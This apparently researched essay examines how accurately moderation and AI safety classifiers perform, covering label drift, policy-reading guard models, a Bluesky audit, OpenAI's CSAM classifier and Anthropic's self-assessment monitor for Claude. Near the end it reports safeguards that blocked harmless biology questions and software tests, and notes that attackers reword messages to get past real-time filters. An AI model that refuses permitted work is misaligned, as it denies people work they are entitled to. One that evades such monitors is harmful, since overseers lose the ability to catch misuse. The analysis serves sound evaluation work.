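Many of these studies gave untrained people a short definition and asked for their opinion. Companies train their reviewers on detailed rules, so the disagreement may have little to do with professional moderation. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) provides good evidence for this. In that study, three randomly assigned groups, 60 annotators in total, labelled the same 200 tweets for hate speech under different instructions.

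| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 74% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 73% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

A short definition didn't help, but detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement. A company that wants consistent labels should clearly write such guidelines.

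But 94% agreement is not enough to measure recall when harm is rare. If every annotator had the same error rate and made mistakes independently, each would be wrong about 3% of the time, six times the error rate that reduced measured recall to 17%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the tweets came from a hate speech dataset and were probably harder to judge than ordinary messages. Gordon and colleagues also cite a study in which experienced moderators of a popular Reddit forum disagreed about 29% of removed posts, with a kappa of 0.46.

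Guidelines also cannot make up for missing context. An annotator who sees only "you know what you did" cannot apply even an excellent policy correctly. CivilComments raters saw each reply without the comment it answered. When other researchers had about 9,900 replies rated again with the earlier comment visible, replies to toxic comments went from 2.5 to 3.4 times as likely to be rated toxic as other replies.

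A company can settle disagreements about values by writing a policy that follows one side's view. This makes labels consistent, and the company can legitimately make that choice for its own product. But the resulting score is valid only for that policy, and only until the policy changes. An operator who relies on a public dataset gets labels based on someone else's choices, which may not be documented. Oesterling and colleagues note that BeaverTails and WildGuard's dataset provide safe or unsafe labels without detailed guidelines.

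Wei and colleagues point out that the accuracy requirement in the EU's Digital Services Act also does not specify whose labels count as correct. A platform could therefore choose the labels that make its classifier look best.

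## When policies, language and models change after labelling

Labels that were correct when annotators made them can later stop matching current policy. This happens through label drift, a change in what a label means or how people apply it.

### Four changes that are easy to confuse

| Change | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate shift | The proportion of harmful items | Hateful comments become four times as common |
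| Content-mix shift | The kinds of harmful and harmless items | Users adopt new words for old insults |
| Classifier change | The model's decisions on the same text | A company retrains its classifier |
| Label drift | The correct label for the same text | A platform allows a claim it used to ban |

*Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a possible base-rate shift. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. If the total number of comments stayed about the same, the base rate quadrupled too.

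In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined word of the same meaning. The correct label should stay the same, but six of the study's 20 models classified more than 10% of the sentences differently after the replacement.

The study also shows that these changes can be hard to tell apart. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful Reddit posts fell from 0.76 in the 2017 sample to 0.60 in the 2022 sample. Di Bonaventura and colleagues attribute such falls to changes in language, but most of this one probably comes from a lower base rate of hateful posts. One small model in the study never identified a hateful post. If it called every post harmless, then judging by its scores, hateful posts made up about half of the 2017 sample and 29% of the 2022 sample. At those base rates, GPT-4o's recall was about 81% in both years, and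 its false-positive rate rose only from about 31% to 36%. The lower base rate alone would have reduced its F1 to about 0.63.

Label drift affects different metrics depending on whether the policy becomes looser or stricter. Suppose a classifier flags 900 of 1,000 harmful test items and 20 of 1,000 harmless ones. The company then reverses the labels of 200 typical items without changing the classifier.

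| Labels | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 90% | 2% | 98% |
| Looser policy: 200 harmful items become allowed | 90% | 17% | 78% |
| Stricter policy: 200 harmless items become banned | 75% | 2% | 98% |

In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a drop of this kind on 50,000 posts from Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social network where they work. Moderators had sorted the posts into four levels by their risk of stirring up hostility between men and women. A revised policy with new exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The average precision of a fine-tuned language model fell from 77% to 65%, and its average recall from 77% to 66%. A model that repeated its old decisions would get roughly 63% of the new labels right, so the fine-tuned model seems to have adjusted very little.

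The researchers' own method, which compares each post with similar labelled ones, lost less than two points, but it needed new labels for the stored posts. The researchers designed the policy change for the benchmark, so 20% is not an estimate of how many labels a real revision would reverse.

### A dated example from Meta

On January 7, 2025, Meta rewrote its hate speech rules for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Schneider (2025) compared the old and new texts in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, written for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms. The table shows how the rewrite would affect labels in an older dataset that followed Meta's rules.

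| Kind of statement | Old label | New label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay people are mentally ill | Banned | Allowed | Explicit permission |
| People should be kept out of a sports league because of their sex or gender | Banned | Allowed | Explicit permission |
| Women are household objects | Banned | Probably allowed | Meta deleted the ban |
| A group of people is to blame for Covid-19 | Banned | Probably allowed | Meta deleted the ban |
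| Members of a religion are mentally ill | Banned | Banned | The general ban remains |

The last row follows from an analysis by EFF, a digital rights group, which notes that Meta still prohibits allegations of mental illness based on other protected characteristics. Two sentences that differ only in the group they insult now need opposite labels. A classifier that learned to flag both from the old labels would be wrong about one of them.

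The deleted bans are less certain evidence. The Independent points out that the public rules only summarise the more detailed ones that moderators use, so a deletion does not prove that Meta now allows the content. Schneider lists comparisons of Black people to farm equipment as newly allowed, but The Independent found that Meta had moved that ban to another line.

Comparing the general definitions would not reveal the change. Meta used to define hate speech as "direct attacks against people — rather than concepts or institutions", and its *Hateful Conduct* policy uses the same words for the renamed category. Meta also revised the old rules often. Their change log lists 25 dated versions between May 2018 and February 2024, about one every three months.

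A label can change even when the rules don't. Meta left up a deepfake video of a British local politician, but its Oversight Board, which reviews such decisions, found that the video contained hate speech against refugees and overturned the decision in *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*. A dataset built from Meta's original decisions would have the wrong label for this video.

### New meanings, new harms and shared names

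*A word changes meaning.* "Gammon" used to mean only ham, but it is now also a political insult in Britain. Labelling "typical gammon" as harmless was once correct, but would be wrong for a comment posted today. Slurs can change in the other direction when the people they target reclaim them.

New kinds of harm can appear after a dataset is labelled. The comments in CivilComments date from 2015 to 2017, so they cannot test whether a classifier recognises attacks that blame an ethnic group for Covid-19. AI agents, which use software tools on a person's behalf, create a broader gap because they can cause harms that categories such as hate or violence do not cover. For example, sending a document may be fine in one application and a serious breach in another.

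*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on DynaBench, a dataset of conversations that come with their own rules. Two versions of Qwen3Guard, which has fixed categories, caught only about 2% of the violations. Its developers did not build it to enforce such rules, so an operator who needs to enforce them could not rely on its much better scores on public prompts.

*Two datasets use the same label for different things.* In RealToxicityPrompts, "toxic" means a high Perspective API score, while in CivilComments it usually means that at least half of the human votes were for "toxic". *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective API itself has two definitions. The public definition requires a comment to be rude and to drive people away, but the instructions for annotators required only one of these. A rude joke that drives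 nobody away is therefore toxic only under the instructions.

Researchers who combine datasets or compare classifiers therefore have to read the definitions and decide which categories correspond, rather than just match category names. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with Llama Guard is sensitive to those choices.

### When a classifier update changes old results

If a classifier supplies the reference labels, retraining it can change them. The labels in RealToxicityPrompts are based on Perspective API scores from 2020. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same prompts in February 2023. The number classified as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs the API, had retrained the model and did not announce every update.

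Many of the old labels were clearly mistakes. For example, the score for a sentence about Semen Padang Football Club, an Indonesian team, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. The newer labels may well be better overall, but anyone still using the old ones would penalise a classifier for correctly allowing that sentence.

The updates also changed comparisons between language models. In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the generated texts behind the toxicity results for 37 models in HELM, a benchmark then about six months old. The share of texts scored as toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models moved in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place. Researchers who score a new method today but copy older results for the methods they compare it with can therefore mistake a change in the API for an improvement in the method.

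This problem may also affect Harsh and colleagues' benchmark, which relies heavily on Perspective API scores. If those scores date from 2020, a later version of the API might give a different label to nearly half of the prompts labelled toxic.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service for Perspective API and offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have published the API's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers will still be able to look up those scores, but not to score new texts with the same model. Hartmann and colleagues warn of a similar risk with OpenAI's moderation service, because OpenAI can change the model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest".

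### When the model underneath changes

Some safety classifiers are small models that score embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model produces to represent text. If the operator updates the language model, the same text may get a different embedding, and a classifier trained on the old embeddings may no longer score it correctly.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem. They trained a simple classifier on embeddings of comments from CivilComments, then added random noise to the test embeddings without changing the classifier. They report that the area under the ROC curve fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than chance. Mean confidence fell only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, and the classifier's confidence was above 0.8 for 72% of its mistakes. An operator who monitored only average confidence could easily miss this failure.

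But this is weak evidence about real updates, because Sahoo and colleagues never tested one. They used random noise, which changes each text's embedding independently, while a real update changes the embeddings of related texts in related ways. A light update might hardly affect the classifier, and a completely new language model might make it useless. The researchers acknowledge that their noise may not resemble real updates and that they do not know how much embeddings change in production.

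The noise was also much larger than the paper suggests. The paper describes a noise level of 0.02 as a rotation of about 1 degree, but its formula adds noise of that size to each of the embedding's 896 numbers. The total noise therefore has a length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.60, compared with 1 for the original embedding, and turns the embedding by about 31 degrees.

The paper also reports a similar collapse when the researchers moved every embedding by the same small amount in the same direction. This is hard to explain, because such a shift should add nearly the same amount to every comment's score and leave the ranking, and so the area under the curve, almost unchanged.

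An operator can test an update to an embedding model by running the existing classifier on the same labelled texts, embedded first with the old model and then with the new one. If the classifier performs worse on the new embeddings, the operator can retrain it before releasing the update.

### Classifiers that read the current policy

An operator can avoid retraining a classifier after each policy change by using one that takes the policy as input along with the content. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, for example, take a written policy supplied by the operator and reason about whether the text violates it.

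OpenAI's *Technical Report* (October 29, 2025) evaluates the two models, which have about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. In an internal test with several policies at once, they got 46.3% and 43.6% of texts right, compared with 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5 Thinking. The scores are low partly because a text counts as right only if the model labels it correctly under every policy. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, but with five policies and independent mistakes, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score about 47%.

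One of two limitations the report names is that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform a flexible model. OpenAI suggests that training such a classifier may be preferable for complex risks, so labels are still needed where accuracy matters most.

The second limitation is that the models are slow and expensive to run on all of a platform's content. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its similar internal model examines. If a small classifier forwards 80% of newly banned content and the larger model catches 90% of what it receives, the system catches 72%. Rewriting the larger model's policy would not help catch the content that the small classifier doesn't forward.

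Models that read a policy also don't always follow it. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) took conversations that broke a rule and deleted that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard, a guard model designed to read policies, did so in only 36%. Reordering the rules also reduced DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%.

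An ordinary F1 score can hide this weakness. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on images that some policies allow and others ban. A policy for medical education, for instance, might allow a nude image that a family service would block. GPT-5.4 and the guard model GuardReasoner-VL-7B both had an average F1 of about 58%. But on a score that gives credit only for handling such policy changes correctly, GPT-5.4 got 45.5 and GuardReasoner-VL-7B got 10.5. The best general model in the study, Gemini 3 Flash, got 50.6. Today's stronger models may do better, but an operator would have to test them on its own policy to know.

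Tests labelled under an old policy cannot show how well a model enforces the current one. On a dataset with Meta's labels from 2024, a model that followed the 2025 policy perfectly would score worse than one that ignored the changes. OpenAI had a similar problem when it tested gpt-oss-safeguard on its 2022 moderation set. It had to adapt one of its current policies to account for later changes, so the F1 of 82.9% does not fully measure how well the model enforces the current rules.

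*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of Bluesky posts, proposes collecting new data continuously as content and policies change. A first step that takes less work after a policy change is to relabel the test items that the new rule affects, along with a random sample of the rest to check for side effects. With 200 newly labelled violations of the new rule, an operator could measure a recall of 90% to within about four percentage points.

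## Precision and recall measured on live traffic

Even when a team builds and relabels a test carefully, the result is only a forecast of how the classifier will perform in deployment. To check it, people have to judge items taken from the running product, and companies rarely publish the results. The main public examples, all from late 2026, are an outside audit of the social network Bluesky, OpenAI's model card for an image classifier, and Anthropic's report on a monitor for its assistant Claude.

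### An audit of Bluesky

Bluesky publishes its moderation decisions as a stream of labels, so outsiders can check them. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, collected the labels that the network's default moderation service put on posts in 2025. Depending on the label and the user's settings, the app hides the post, shows a warning before it or only displays a badge.

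The researchers measured precision on 1,000 posts that already had a label. They measured recall on 1,000 random posts from everything users published, because a sample of labelled posts leaves out the harm that moderation missed. Two of the researchers judged each post safe or unsafe under Bluesky's policies, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed on 91% of posts, with a kappa of 0.802, which is high for this kind of task.

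The researchers judged 837 of the 1,000 labelled posts unsafe, so precision was 0.837. They found 27 unsafe posts in the random sample, and Bluesky had labelled 6 of them, so recall was 0.222. On these figures, Bluesky is usually right when it labels a post but misses nearly four fifths of unsafe posts. Both figures depend heavily on how the researchers drew the samples.

### Why precision could be 84% or 95%

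The precision sample contained 111 or 112 posts for each of nine labels.

| Label | Mostly applied by | Posts with the label | Median delay | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porn | Software | 7,360,828 | 5.5 seconds | 1.000 |
| Sexual | Software | 2,243,593 | 6.2 seconds | 0.856 |
| Nudity | Software | 271,246 | 8.1 seconds | 0.937 |
| Rude | People | 219,712 | 8.4 days | 0.509 |
| Sexual-figurative (art) | People | 134,942 | 10.8 days | 0.955 |
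| Graphic media | Software | 93,788 | 4.9 seconds | 0.802 |
| Intolerant | People | 38,021 | 13.0 days | 0.667 |
| Threat | People | 11,640 | 10.8 days | 0.892 |
| Self-harm | Software | 10,187 | 10.2 seconds | 0.919 |

Equal samples are a good way to compare labels, but they give the self-harm label as much weight as the porn label, which is about 700 times as common. Estimating the share of all Bluesky's labels that are correct requires weighting each label by how often Bluesky applied it, which raises the precision from 0.837 to about 0.95.

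That figure depends heavily on the porn label, which makes up 71% of the total and had no errors in its sample. Because that sample had only 111 posts, the label's true error rate could still be close to 3%, which would lower the weighted precision by about two points. All six labelled posts in the random sample were unsafe, but six posts are too few to distinguish a precision of 0.84 from one of 0.95.

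The same weighting lowers the precision of labels applied mostly by people from 0.755 to 0.68, because "rude" is both the most common of these labels and the least precise. For labels applied mostly by software, the weighted precision is 0.96. The software mostly handles explicit images while the moderators handle insults, so these figures don't show that Bluesky's software is better than its moderators.

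The annotators also lacked context that the moderators may have had. Of the posts labelled "rude" in the sample, 97% were replies, and the annotators saw each one without the post it answered. They often noted that they needed more context to call a post unsafe. They agreed with Bluesky on 71.5% of replies and 90.9% of other posts. Missing context cannot explain the whole gap, because replies are also more likely to have the labels people find hardest to agree on. Among threats, agreement was slightly higher on replies than on other posts, although only 16 of the threats were not replies.

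Some of the software's apparent mistakes came from images that look harmful out of context, such as film stills, album covers and body art that resembles self-harm. The precision figure doesn't count other mistakes, because the audit checked whether a labelled post was unsafe but not whether it had the right label. A drawing wrongly labelled "porn" could therefore count as a correct flag. This matters because Bluesky applied the label for sexual art mainly after users appealed against such mistakes.

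The researchers could also retrieve only about two thirds of the posts that Bluesky labelled in 2025. Some of the others no longer existed. If people tended to delete the clearest violations, precision measured on the surviving posts would be too low.

### Recall from 27 posts

The recall figure of 22% is based on 6 of 27 posts, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 11% to 41%. The audit is good evidence that Bluesky's moderation misses more than half of what the annotators considered harmful, but the sample is too small to show reliably whether it misses 60% or almost 90%.

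The 27 posts also include two very different kinds of harm. Ten belonged in categories that Bluesky mostly leaves to software, and it had labelled six, a recall of 60% (with an interval from 31% to 83%). The other 17 belonged in categories that people handle, and it had labelled none. Singh and colleagues point out that moderators cannot read every post and usually see only those that users report or that reach them some other way. A developer would learn little about how well the image software works from the combined recall of 22%.

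The result for the other 17 posts depends on the annotators' standards. They rejected about half of Bluesky's "rude" labels, so they and the moderators either drew the line in different places or had different information. If five of the 21 missed posts were harmless, recall would be 6 out of 22, or 27%. The kappa of 0.802 doesn't rule this out, because it covers both samples together, and agreement beyond chance may well have been lower among the random posts, where unsafe content was rare.

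Recall also ignores delay. A post counts as caught if Bluesky eventually labelled it, but 95% of "threat" labels arrived more than two hours after the post, and half arrived more than ten days after. Many people may have read the threat by then. Porn labels usually arrive within seconds, so the same recall for porn would prevent much more exposure.

A label doesn't always restrict a post. By default, Bluesky shows posts labelled as nudity or sexual art without a warning. The audit counts these labels as successful detections, which is reasonable, but they don't reduce the harm rate for users who keep the default settings.

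### When the classifier sees it and the system does not act

To label images automatically, Bluesky uses a commercial model from the company Hive, which scores each image in about a hundred visual categories, such as sexual activity or blood. Bluesky's own program, Automod, then applies fixed rules to some of those scores. For example, it adds the self-harm label if the self-harm score is at least 0.96.

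Singh and colleagues rebuilt this pipeline from public code to find out why it misses harmful images. The code dates from April 2024, and Bluesky may have changed its rules since. The copy flagged 311 of 336 image posts that Bluesky had labelled, so it was still close to the original.

They then searched a sample of 40 million posts for the unlabelled image post that most resembled each of the 336. The rebuilt pipeline flagged 47 of these lookalikes. Two annotators examined the other 289 and judged 36 of them unsafe. The misses had two causes:

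- *The score was too low for the rule.* In 22 posts, Hive's model gave a relevant category a score of at least 0.55, but Automod's threshold was higher.
- *No rule used the score.* In 14 posts, the model gave a score of at least 0.80 to a category that Automod ignores, such as cleavage or generally suggestive content.

The model had therefore detected something relevant in all 36 posts. A benchmark with a threshold of 0.5 would count the first 22 as detected, but Bluesky, using the same scores, let them through. The system's recall depends on the operator's thresholds and rules, what users report and what moderators have time to read, as well as on the classifier.

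Some of these misses may be deliberate. Bluesky might have decided that a picture showing cleavage needs no label, in which case the disagreement is about policy. Lower thresholds would catch some of the 22 but would also create false alarms. The annotators considered 253 of the 289 lookalikes harmless, and it is unclear from the audit how many of those a lower threshold would also flag.

Singh and colleagues describe the 36 misses, 10.7% of the 336 lookalikes, as a lower bound on the recall lost to automated labelling. But the 10.7% cannot be converted into recall, because recall is calculated over harmful posts, and most of the lookalikes are harmless posts that resemble harmful ones. The random sample is better evidence of how often harmful posts get missed, though the lookalike analysis explains how it happens.

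### OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images

OpenAI tested its classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) offline, on stored images with known labels, and online, on images from a running product. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US nonprofit that runs a reporting hotline, gave OpenAI access to restricted data from past cases for training and testing.

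OpenAI's model card for a CSAM classifier is the first of its kind, according to ROOST, a nonprofit that makes open-source safety tools. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) reports that the card explains why precision on held-out test images can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. By Bayes' rule, a low base rate of CSAM among ordinary uploads would be enough to cause such a difference.

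The way platforms combine their tools can widen the gap. Many platforms first compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, a method called hash matching, and use the classifier mainly to find new images. If hash matching has already removed the known images, a smaller share of the remaining ones is abusive, so the classifier's precision falls. Images from past cases may also be easier to recognise than the new ones the classifier has to find.

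In its online evaluation, OpenAI compared the new CSAM classifier with its existing tool on images users had uploaded. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). An image flagged by the new classifier would therefore be about twice as likely to be abusive as one flagged by the existing tool (1 / 0.52 = 1.92).

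This comparison alone does not give the precision of either tool. The table shows three possibilities for every 1,000 images the old tool flags, assuming both tools find the same number of abusive images.

| Precision of old tool | Abusive images found by each | Precision of new tool | False flags, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 19% | 900 → 420 |
| 30% | 300 | 58% | 700 → 220 |
| 50% | 500 | 96% | 500 → 20 |

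The new tool would be a clear improvement in all three cases because it would halve the number of disturbing images reviewers have to look at, without finding less abuse. But a platform planning its review queue needs to know whether a fifth of the flags are correct or nearly all of them.

The comparison also leaves recall unknown. Two tools that find the same number of images could both be catching 90% of the abuse or both 40%, and they might not find the same images. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* describes two common designs, one that learns from real abuse images and another that combines a nudity detector with an age estimator. The second can miss images in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. Measuring recall requires the total number of abuse images, which hotline statistics cannot supply because, as ROOST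 notes, they reflect how much companies detect and report rather than how much abuse there is.

### Three partners and three different measures

Three companies tested OpenAI's classifier before its release, and Newsroom America gives one result for each.

| Company | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal, which hosts image and video generators | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Precision above a high threshold |
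| invideo AI, which makes a video generator | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | Share of flagged cases that led to a particular action |
| SafetyKit, a content moderation company | The classifier detected 90% of cases with drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall on one kind of content |

The first two results, 72% and 25%, may differ from the true precision, because fal counted only high-confidence flags and a reviewer at invideo AI might confirm that an image breaks the rules without banning the user. The two platforms' users also upload or generate different things, so a third platform could not use either number to forecast its own precision.

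A correct flag on an image can also lead to a wrong conclusion about a person. *One Law, Two Problems* (Wilde, 2026) reports that prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations in 2024 because the people referred to them had done nothing wrong. Hijackers had taken over their social media accounts and posted abuse material, which automated detection then flagged. The detectors may have been right about every image. In such a case, precision would be high per image but zero per suspect.

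### Lower recall for images of Black children

The model card also reports results by estimated age, race and sex. The main detection signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images whose subjects were tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Its miss rate was therefore 2.5 to 4 times as high for Black subjects. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that, if the test set is realistic, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected.

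The gap also affects forecasts of overall recall. Suppose the classifier catches 61.3% of images tagged as Black and 87% of all others. Overall recall is then 86% if 5% of the abuse images on a platform show Black children, and 77% if 40% do.

This result comes from the offline evaluation. Checking flagged images in a live product would probably not have revealed it, because reviewers who see only flagged images can count false alarms but not the abuse that the classifier missed. An operator could measure excellent precision for every group and still fail to notice that the classifier misses more than a third of the abuse in one of them. An offline test with known abuse images is more informative than an online precision check for finding such gaps.

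The cause is not clear from the figures. Rodriguez and colleagues note that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance, and that classifiers trained on other data, such as the UK's national database of abuse images, may perform quite differently. They add that no other developer publishes such a card, so nobody can tell whether competing tools do better. It would be a mistake to choose a competitor just because it has disclosed no such gap. ROOST adds that OpenAI's classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video.

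### Agreement with a stronger classifier

In Anthropic's self-assessment monitor, Claude judges its own conversations for misuse. The system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it is, whether Claude refused and how urgently a person should review the conversation, and adds a one-sentence explanation. The user doesn't see the instruction or the assessment.

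The method takes little extra compute because Claude has already processed the conversation. It adds less than 2% to the compute used to run the model, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report. A separate model that rereads the whole conversation can use far more.

On the model Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful and 94% of those that it rated high priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These rates measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which is another language model with written instructions. The 78% can therefore differ from recall, the share of truly harmful conversations that self-assessment caught.

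Suppose 1,000 conversations in a million are truly harmful. The stronger classifier flags 1,000 conversations, but 200 of those flags are mistakes, and it misses 200 harmful conversations. Self-assessment flags 780 of the 1,000 conversations that the classifier flagged. Its true recall could be anywhere between 58% and 98%, depending on how many of the classifier's mistakes it repeats and how many of the missed conversations it catches.

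| What self-assessment flags | Harmful conversations caught | True recall |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 of the stronger classifier's mistakes, and none of the harm it missed | 580 of 1,000 | 58% |
| 78% of the correct flags, 78% of the mistakes and 78% of the missed harm | 780 of 1,000 | 78% |
| None of the mistakes, and all of the harm it missed | 980 of 1,000 | 98% |

The bottom row is unlikely if the two models tend to miss the same harms, and there is reason to think they might. According to 凤凰网, Claude learned the task from example assessments written by another Claude model, Claude Mythos Preview. Later training rewarded Claude for giving priority scores close to Mythos Preview's. If Mythos Preview or a closely related model was also the reference, the 78% partly measures how well the training worked. Any harm that both models miss doesn't affect the figure.

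The false-positive rate has the same limitation. If self-assessment flags a harmful conversation that the stronger classifier missed, the comparison counts the flag as a false positive. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods did not identify, so at least some of these flags may be correct.

A false-positive rate of 1% would usually mean low precision. In the example, self-assessment would flag about 9,990 conversations that the stronger classifier did not, so only 7% of its flags would match the classifier's. Anthropic can tolerate this because it doesn't block conversations over a single flag. It groups the flags by organisation each day and refers organisations with repeated serious flags to its safety team. If false alarms were independent, a customer with 100 harmless conversations would have less than a one-in-ten-million chance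 of getting ten or more flags. But they are unlikely to be independent. A computer-security company may have hundreds of harmless conversations about hacking, and a monitor that wrongly flags one of them will probably wrongly flag others.

### Results that change with the model and the use

The quality of self-assessment depends a lot on the model. 凤凰网 reports a test of four models of different sizes, each with a false-positive rate of 1%. The smallest had a recall of about 16% and the largest 96%. One Claude model's recall therefore poorly predicts another's, even with the same method. A customer who switches to a smaller model to save money could get much weaker monitoring.

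Self-assessment also seems to generalise to kinds of misuse that were missing from its training data. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from that data, recall in those areas hardly fell, and for fraud it remained at 80% to 90% or more. This is better evidence than a test on familiar categories, because new kinds of misuse will appear after release.

The method did much worse as a real-time filter. It reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, so it stopped about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Attackers who get blocked learn which message triggered the filter and can reword it. Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment in the background, where users get no such feedback. The same classifier can have very different recall depending on what the operator does with its flags.

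O'Shei (2026) also argues, in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, that a prompt that tricks Claude does not automatically trick a small separate moderation model, though that model may understand less. With self-assessment, the model that has just fallen for the trick has to recognise it. This is a good reason to keep an independent check, but it does not show that self-assessment fails in such cases. Testing whether it does would require Anthropic to report recall separately for conversations in which someone had successfully manipulated Claude.

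### What companies publish about other deployed classifiers

Most other production figures are flag rates or intervention rates, which require no human labels. They measure how often users encounter a safeguard, but not how often it is right.

The word "flag" can be ambiguous. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. A flag from the first classifier does not itself lead to a refusal, so that classifier can have a higher false-positive rate without annoying users.

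Suppose 100 in every million exchanges are harmful. A low-compute classifier flags 95% of the harmful exchanges and 5% of the harmless ones, and passes everything it flags to a more accurate classifier. The second classifier flags 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives and 1% of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Exchanges flagged | Share of all traffic | Harmful ones among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
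| Cheap classifier | 50,090 | 5% | 95 | 0.2% |
| Accurate classifier | 590 | 0.06% | 90 | 15% |

A company could truthfully report a flag rate of 5% or 0.06% for this system. Someone who tested only the lightweight classifier would find a false-positive rate of 5% and might wrongly conclude that the product refuses one in twenty harmless requests.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that a safeguard for Claude Fable 5 triggers in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live*. Claude Opus 4.8 then handles the request. This rate is not comparable to the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's classifiers for weapons content flagged, because the two figures cover different safeguards and the first counts sessions, which can contain many messages. If each session had 20 messages and the safeguard triggered independently on 0.26% of them, it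 would trigger in about 5% of sessions.

The average also hides differences between users. Tech Jack Solutions points out that it means little to someone whose ordinary requests are the kind that trigger the safeguard. If all the interventions fell in a tenth of sessions, up to half of those sessions would be affected. A security developer's sessions might be in that tenth every day, while someone who uses Claude for recipes might never see the safeguard.

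## What documented incidents add

Audits like the one of Bluesky are rare, but lawsuits, company letters and news reports describe cases in which a safeguard failed. The classifier caused only some of these failures. The table sorts the cases in this section by what went wrong and gives the source for each.

| What went wrong | Case | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier missed the content | A teenager's last photo to ChatGPT, April 2025 | Allegation in a lawsuit |
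| It flagged the content, but the response was too weak | The same teenager's messages | Allegation in a lawsuit |
| It flagged the content, but the response was too weak | The Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, June 2025 | OpenAI confirms the flag, the ban and the decision not to call the police |
| No category covered the harm | Emotional dependence on ChatGPT | Allegation in a lawsuit |
| The classifier was not running | Contractors' chats with Claude, May 2025 to April 2026 | Anthropic's own disclosure |
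| The classifier blocked harmless work | Biology questions and software tests on Claude Fable 5, from June 2026 | Anthropic's statements and testers' reports |

### An image that scored 0%

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI. Their *First Amended Complaint*, written by the law firm Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image he sent. Hours before his death he uploaded a photograph of a noose, which the system scored 0% for self-harm, according to the complaint.

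The complaint compares this with an accuracy of "up to 99.8%" on self-harm content, a figure it attributes to OpenAI's documentation. Even if that figure held on live traffic, the filter's recall could be anything from 0% to 100%. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages are about suicide, and at that rate a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.95% accurate.

OpenAI's published scores for self-harm, such as an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.841, cover only text, so they do not apply to the kind of input the system allegedly missed.

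A public set of self-harm images might have exposed a weakness with pictures that show no person or injury, but it probably would not have settled how the system should score this photograph of a knotted belt. An annotator who saw the photograph without the conversation might well have labeled it harmless. According to the complaint, the conversation already contained 42 discussions of hanging. A classifier that scores each upload separately can match that annotator's label and still miss the emergency.

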